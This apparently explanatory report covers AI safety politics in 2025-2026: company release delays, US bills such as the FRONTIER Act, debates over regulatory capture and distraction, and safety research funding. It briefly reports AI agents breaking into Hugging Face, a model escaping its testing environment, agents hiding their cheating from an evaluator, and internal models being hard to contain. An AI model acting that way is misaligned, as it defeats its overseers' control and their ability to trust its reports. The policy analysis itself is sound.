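Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

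The account fits Anthropic's conduct, though "many employees" is imprecise and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. Huang's suggestion that companies simply not release unsafe products would not help much, because an internal model can do AI research and cause trouble without being released.

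Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised several AI companies on safety until hours before he spoke at a New York conference in mid-November. At the conference, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

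### What changed and what companies only proposed

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | What commerce or competition also explains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | At work, subject to redaction | They reassure customers, investors and legislators |
| Published data on progress | Both companies have released some | Each gets credit for being open |
| OpenAI's pause in training after the break-in | Altman says the incident forced it | The company had to repair its security |
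| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks, until January | It used the time for security work that also protects its secrets |
| Anthropic's wait before new models help with research | 14 days, as an experiment | A short wait costs little against rivals |
| Shared limits on capability | Proposed | A shared limit would hold back rivals too |
| Agreements among companies and with China | Proposed | Competition law and rivalry stand in the way |

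Anthropic's delay is the most costly step any company has taken voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It had good commercial reasons to fix so many faults, whatever it believed about superintelligence. Its newly listed shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. Many factors affect a morning's share price, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

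The 14-day wait is a much smaller commitment. Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. For a company that trains such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, compared with 50 to 75% for the waits he recommended. The effect would be smaller in practice because older models can keep doing research during the wait. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The Information estimates that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Anthropic needs a great deal of revenue to pay for them.

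In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He called for a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a way to pace the whole frontier. Such a law would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, because the company already does some of these things. It would also remove the main excuse for doing so little, that others would race ahead.

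### Sceptics, dissenters and the break-in

Outside sceptics had little visible effect on the companies' plans. LeCun had blamed the break-ins on poor security, and companies did improve their security, but they would have had to do so anyway. Amodei's limit on the speed of self-improvement resembles Arvind Narayanan's suggestion that regulators should target a closed loop of AI building AI, but this is weak evidence of Narayanan's influence because many people had warned about the same loop.

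Employees had more influence, though Coxon's is easy to overestimate. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) cites The New York Times as noting that Amodei's essay came just days after Coxon resigned. But Amodei had signed the July statement more than six weeks earlier, so Coxon cannot have convinced him that AI companies might need to slow down. The resignation may have affected when he published the essay, or how far he went in it.

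The break-in probably mattered more than any resignation. Altman, long a leading advocate of fast progress, said in July that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that companies might have to pace development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons.

Events at OpenAI in 2024 offer a rough comparison. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team and stopped enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, but did not slow down. His warning was much like Coxon's, but no break-in had made it seem urgent. Far fewer colleagues publicly joined him, and AI was contributing much less to its own development, so the comparison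 cannot show how much difference the break-in made.

Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some applicants cite a practice only to show that they would fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which speeds up the race it wants to slow.

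## Warnings from interested parties: Congress and the White House, 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman sell the technology they warn about, and most of the people who told Washington to ignore them also had money at stake. American politicians had to decide how much to believe each side. Their judgments changed between 2025 and 2026, but White House policy changed much less.

### GPT-5 as proof that the warnings were wrong

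OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had spent two years raising expectations, and many users found it only a modest improvement. Two days later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, but that several companies' models had instead bunched together on the benchmarks. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

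Sacks had a point that no company had pulled away from the rest. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies were still rarely more than a few months apart in late 2026. But few of the people Sacks meant had predicted a runaway AI for 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of that kind, put it two years later. GPT-5's cool reception also reflected how much people had hoped for, rather than what the model could do. METR estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model four months earlier. That increase was slightly faster than the long-run trend.

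The administration had chosen its policy before GPT-5 came out. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that Congress should set one standard, but the bill contained no such standard. Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it. Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

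The push for preemption began in May, so GPT-5's reception in August cannot have caused it. Sacks used the disappointment to defend a position he and his allies already held. In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his own fear of AI, Sacks went further and accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

### From Mythos to "hoax"

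In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity around the start of June, though Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release.

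Trump rejected the September calls to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

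Trump did not doubt what AI could do. At the United Nations a week later, he proposed dropping the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", and said that whoever won superintelligence would win outright, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His advisers had opposed restrictions in 2025 because superintelligence was not coming soon, but in 2026 he opposed them because it was coming and America had to get there first. The administration kept its conclusion after nearly reversing its main premise, so that premise was probably not the reason for its opposition.

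Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the industry's fears of extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown by every leading American company would lose the same ground whether or not a law required it. Johnson could answer that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown in a day, while Congress takes months to repeal a law.

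Other Republicans disagreed with him. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Tillis, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but thought the industry should write the first rules itself. Democrats were divided too. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, while others wanted safety reviews or mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

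### The main bills

The four proposals that drew the most attention depend on different beliefs about AI. None had become law by early December.

| Sponsors | What it would do | What must be true of AI for it to work | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Require published safety rules, audits and outside verification, and allow emergency orders | The dangerous models are those that took the most computing, and outsiders can judge their risk | In committee since July; revised summary in November |
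| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Tests can reveal a loss of control before it happens | Introduced in 2025; no floor vote |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | People will notice a rogue system in time and still be able to turn it off | Introduced; no floor vote |
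| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Superintelligence is possible, and its warning signs can be defined in advance | Unveiled on 23 September |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need safety rules and a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, who could see their unredacted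 records at any time.

If a verifier concluded that a disaster was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Companies could be fined up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order, which is nearly three quarters of a day's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. The limit for most other violations would be $1 million a day.

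The bill's definition of acceptable risk would bring the experts' disagreement into every assessment, because verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The two groups in the 2023 forecasting study gave final estimates of 20% and 0.12% for the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a verifier who shared one group's views might reject a model that the other group would pass. The Commerce Department could narrow this gap by writing rules on how to estimate the risk, but the bill does not specify a method.

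The bill's computing threshold has the same weakness as California's. Some of the strongest models of 2026 took fewer operations to train than the threshold, so they might escape the bill's reporting rules. According to the summary, officials could raise the threshold, but it does not mention lowering it.

Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the bill on 4 June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have prompted it. But the break-ins did help the sponsors argue for it. In a July release from Trahan, a supporter mentions a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

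Most of the dispute was over preemption. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The narrower July version would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier models. Its sponsors aim it at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would leave alone state laws on children, on how people use AI and on the states' own purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, still objected to the preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no protected way to report violations. The omission matters here because employees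 are best placed to reveal whether a company believes its own warnings.

Sanders and Casar's ban would apply to AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying their own functions. Under a strict reading, the ban might cover models already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping a beginner with biological weapons, and OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from an evaluator. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so the new department would have to decide how much deception or help would bring a system under the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

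In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill but had not published its text. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

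Anthropic was also writing its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. It would have made the government persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking anything, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model and the company would then contest the order. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

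### Whether the alarm is a bid for favourable rules

Sacks, Timnit Gebru and many others suspect that AI companies warn about their products to get laws that suit them, or to advertise how powerful the products are. The argument that lawmakers should therefore ignore the warnings needs four premises:

1. AI companies gain from frightening people.
2. The rules they ask for would protect them from competitors or from stricter rules.
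3. Their executives do not believe what they say in public, or would say it whether or not it was true.
4. A warning given for gain is no reason to think the danger is real.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation for their own benefit. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal control. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to catch up. An AI company can likewise benefit from required audits that start-ups cannot afford. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and a warning that AI might seize the internet could make the company look more valuable to investors.

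Frightening people can also hurt an AI company. Trump attacked Amodei by name, and customers may avoid a product whose maker calls it dangerous. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, which were expected to lead to tougher oversight. If investors thought regulation protected the leading companies, those companies' shares would probably have held up better. Many things move share prices, though, and Anthropic's interests differ from those of Nvidia or Meta.

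Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which is the kind of barrier the capture theory predicts. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Documents that *Time* obtained in 2023 showed that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk while Altman publicly called for regulation. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

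Anthropic's record fits the theory less well. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, when silence would have pleased the administration, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September. But its leaked 2026 draft would have overridden state laws and would not have required the company to use licensed evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates thought stricter than Anthropic's draft, puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, so it would be a poor way to keep small rivals out. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June version, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

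The companies therefore mostly sought a single set of light rules. This is good evidence that they pursue their own interests when a bill is being written, but it does little to show that they invented the danger to obtain the bill, since the easiest way to get light rules is to deny that there is any danger.

Rules requiring audits and reports are cheap for companies that sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so supporting them is weak evidence of either sincerity or cunning. A limit on the pace of development would be expensive, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the only sizeable cost of that kind that any company has accepted.

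Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not exist until that December, so he had no AI company to advertise. Private emails made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI express the same fear as the public statements, along with ambition. They show that Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in spring 2015 partly because he thought nobody could stop AI from being built and preferred that Google not get there first. They also show that founders worried in 2017 about one person gaining control of a superintelligence.

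More recent evidence points the same way. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon said executives toned down their fears for the press, and that Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. Axios found that many employees privately doubted their companies could release their strongest models safely. Internal papers from the tobacco and oil industries showed that companies were more worried in private than in public. Nobody has yet produced a memo showing the opposite for AI, with executives dismissing the danger they describe to Congress. Such a memo would be near-conclusive evidence for the publicity theory, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, since sensible people do not write such memos.

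A warning can be self-interested and still true. Philip Morris wanted the 2009 tobacco law for its own reasons, and cigarettes were still killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Samrat X and Sharma make the same point about AI by adding a fourth camp to the usual three, people who think that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. Many of those giving warnings also have no such motive. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed not unreasonable, though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

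### Stakes among sceptics and opponents

Opponents of regulation cannot fairly treat a financial interest as disqualifying. Sacks came to the White House from a venture capital firm. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept 449 investments with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest.

Yann LeCun's company AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026, with Nvidia among the investors, on the promise that large language models are a dead end. He gains if people believe him, but he had argued for a different approach since at least 2022, before he had this stake and against the interests of his employer, Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. His opposition to SB 1047 fits Meta's interests much better, because Meta gave its models away and the bill would have made developers answerable for modified copies.

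Jensen Huang has the most obvious interest, since Nvidia's sales depend on how fast AI companies build. The company has also misjudged chip smuggling. In 2025 Anthropic supported tighter limits on chip exports and described people smuggling chips into China in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". That December, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips.

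Leading the Future, a campaign organisation backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, also opposed candidates who supported state AI laws. Brockman later joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted a single federal rule instead of state laws.

The other side has donors too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brad Carson, the former congressman who co-founded it, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. This connection is relevant to that group's complaints about the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic is unlikely to have dictated them, because the group asks for stronger rules than Anthropic's own draft contained.

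### How far to discount an interested claim

A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were serious. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. A disinterested expert might warn 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 20% if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, hearing that warning should raise the lawmaker's estimate to 50%. An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% if it isn't, so his warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. If he would be equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

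It should not fall below 20%. Politicians who conclude from Amodei's interests that the danger is imaginary have made this mistake, as has anyone who decides that AI must be dangerous because Huang says it isn't. The discount should also be set separately for each claim. Amodei's opinion that more time would make AI safer deserves a large discount because his company leads the race. OpenAI's report that its agents broke into Hugging Face deserves hardly any, because it embarrassed the company and Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

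Claims that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. Huang's remark in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control deserves more weight than his later "0% chance", since chipmakers rarely tell customers to slow down. For the same reason, the part of Anthropic's case that METR checked from the inside deserves more weight than anything in Amodei's essays.

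### What the politicians' disbelief followed

Some policymakers became more worried after demonstrations of dangerous abilities, as they should have if they were judging by evidence. The White House moved after Mythos, and on 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, cited the attack on Hugging Face when they asked their leaders for urgent action. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes them calling the incidents "warning shots". Half a year earlier, Trump's officials had been calling such concerns exaggerated.

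Party affiliation explains less than one might expect. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored three of the four main bills, and 99 senators voted against the moratorium. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same event on AI. But Republican leaders in Congress, who decide which bills get a vote, stayed close to the president's position. Tillis, who was not seeking reelection, was among those who contradicted the president. He is only one case, but hostility to the industry does not explain his dissent, since he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025.

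Trump and Johnson most often gave rivalry with China as their reason, though it fits the administration's conduct less well than their words. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. These chips were far better than any Nvidia could then legally sell in China, and a government mainly worried about losing to China would have been reluctant to supply them. Fear of China also didn't lead everyone to the same policy. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards.

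A mixed explanation best fits the record. Evidence of AI's hacking abilities changed officials' positions on security, where a response placed little burden on the industry. But the president continued to oppose anything that would slow American companies, and leaders in his party adopted his position along with whichever argument he was using at the time.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers and will take over in January 2027. They cannot claim a mandate on AI, which Smith notes was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but their majorities will let them choose committee chairs, hold hearings and demand documents from companies. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so even the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted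 News Service.

Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) expects this to push Democrats towards lighter rules that the White House could accept. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need dozens of Republicans to oppose their own president, and only three signed the September letter.

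## Research funding and the argument over distraction

Congress decides budgets as well as laws, and government money is one of several sources of funding for research on the dangers of AI. Critics focused on present harms say that talk of extinction draws this money, and officials' attention, away from people AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

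### Three premises

The distraction argument needs three premises:

1. People have a fixed amount of attention for AI's harms, so more attention to catastrophe means less for everything else.
2. Funders and officials follow that attention.
3. Research on catastrophe and research on present harms compete for the same money and people.

Worries about AI can reinforce each other, contrary to the first premise, which treats them as rivals. Someone alarmed by a story about rogue agents may become more willing to regulate hiring software. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this is the normal case. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' common claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

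In some settings, such as a meeting, time is limited and attention to one risk does take away from another. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, sudden leaps in ability and loss of control, and only one dealt with harm to society. The organisers replied that other bodies were already working on bias and disinformation. Because a document can be made longer, President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered both kinds of harm.

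### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first premise on members of the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

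Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
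|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made. Six of the seven changes run against the distraction argument, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, had a p-value close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 but did not recur in the larger third study. Every group also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and rated present harms as more likely.

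The experiments cannot show the effect of years of coverage, since each participant read five headlines in one sitting. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a foundation has to divide one budget among them. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not spending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that their result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

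People trying to raise alarm about AI have some reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern. They think warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

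### Philanthropic money

Private donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by its head of AI safety grants, the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

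Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each donor gives. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher because it includes two funds in full, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
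| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The totals are rough because some funders give through others and some of the 2026 money may not arrive. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

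The second premise, that funders follow attention, fits Coefficient badly, since it was making grants for AI safety years before ChatGPT. It gave two reasons for speeding up in 2026. One was that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, as did the head of its AI grants, who cited rapid progress, coding agents and AI companies' revenue. The other was that new donors might soon arrive and the field should be ready for them. It did not cite public alarm. Since the funder itself gave the first reason, it is strong evidence that expert opinion influenced its budget.

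Funding also influences expert opinion, because Coefficient pays for some of the research that informs it. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. There is little sign so far that this has biased the results. Epoch's October test, in which models failed to match a human invention, went against expectations of rapid self-improvement.

Coefficient's spending also counts against the third premise. Its other big causes are global health and farm animals, so money it did not spend on AI safety would more probably have gone to malaria nets than to a study of biased hiring software. Foundations that support work on AI's present harms gave more after the warnings of spring 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of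 $570,000 over five years. Ford also increased its yearly support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a joint programme that aims to make AI serve ordinary people.

That comes to $100 million a year, or about a twentieth of what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Funding for work on present harms has grown, but funding for work on catastrophic risk has grown much faster. A critic could reasonably object to that imbalance, but this is different from claiming that catastrophic risk work took money from work on present harms.

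Competition for people is more plausible. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to attract talent, and says staff time is the main limit on its own work. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute, run by the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A young researcher who could study either discrimination or loss of control will find many more jobs in loss of control. Nobody has counted how many chose it for that reason. Both fields face more competition from companies building AI. Anthropic's recent agreements for computing power alone are worth up to about 280 times what all these donors expect to give in 2026.

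### Two government institutes and their new names

The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in late 2023 both changed their names in 2025. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or free speech, although its original remit had included harms to society. It gained a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also continued to research catastrophic risk, and helped set up the Alignment Project, a fund now worth more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The institute still lists testing leading models before release as part of its work.

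This decision fits the distraction argument better than any other funding decision described here. The government kept risks with "security implications" and dropped bias, and a critic can plausibly argue that two years of talk about catastrophe had shaped which risks ministers took seriously. But ministers had other motives. They wanted AI investment, and the new American administration disliked anything that sounded like policing speech. No document shows which motive mattered most.

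The American change was more drastic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. Three months earlier, *Wired* had reported that the institute's outside partners received new agreements without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The deleted terms included vocabulary used by warners and by critics focused on present harms. By March 2026 the centre's focus areas, as listed by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), were spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI sell abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use and protecting American AI from adversaries.

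CAISI was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026, becoming CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order makes "superintelligence" less useful in the expert dispute, since the official American term now includes ordinary chatbots.

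DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, planned £66 million for its AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, which it said would maintain current operations. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the government spreads this evenly over the three years from April 2027, the yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The same package included £165 million for defence against AI-related biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

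The American centre has $10 million a year, about one eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, though others think being closer to the president could bring more money. Some work continues through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test by the company Scale AI that helps agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

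The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's overall budget from $1.18 billion (excluding projects chosen by members of Congress) to $854 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, study of Chinese models, and promotion of American AI. In June a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

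### Science agencies and companies

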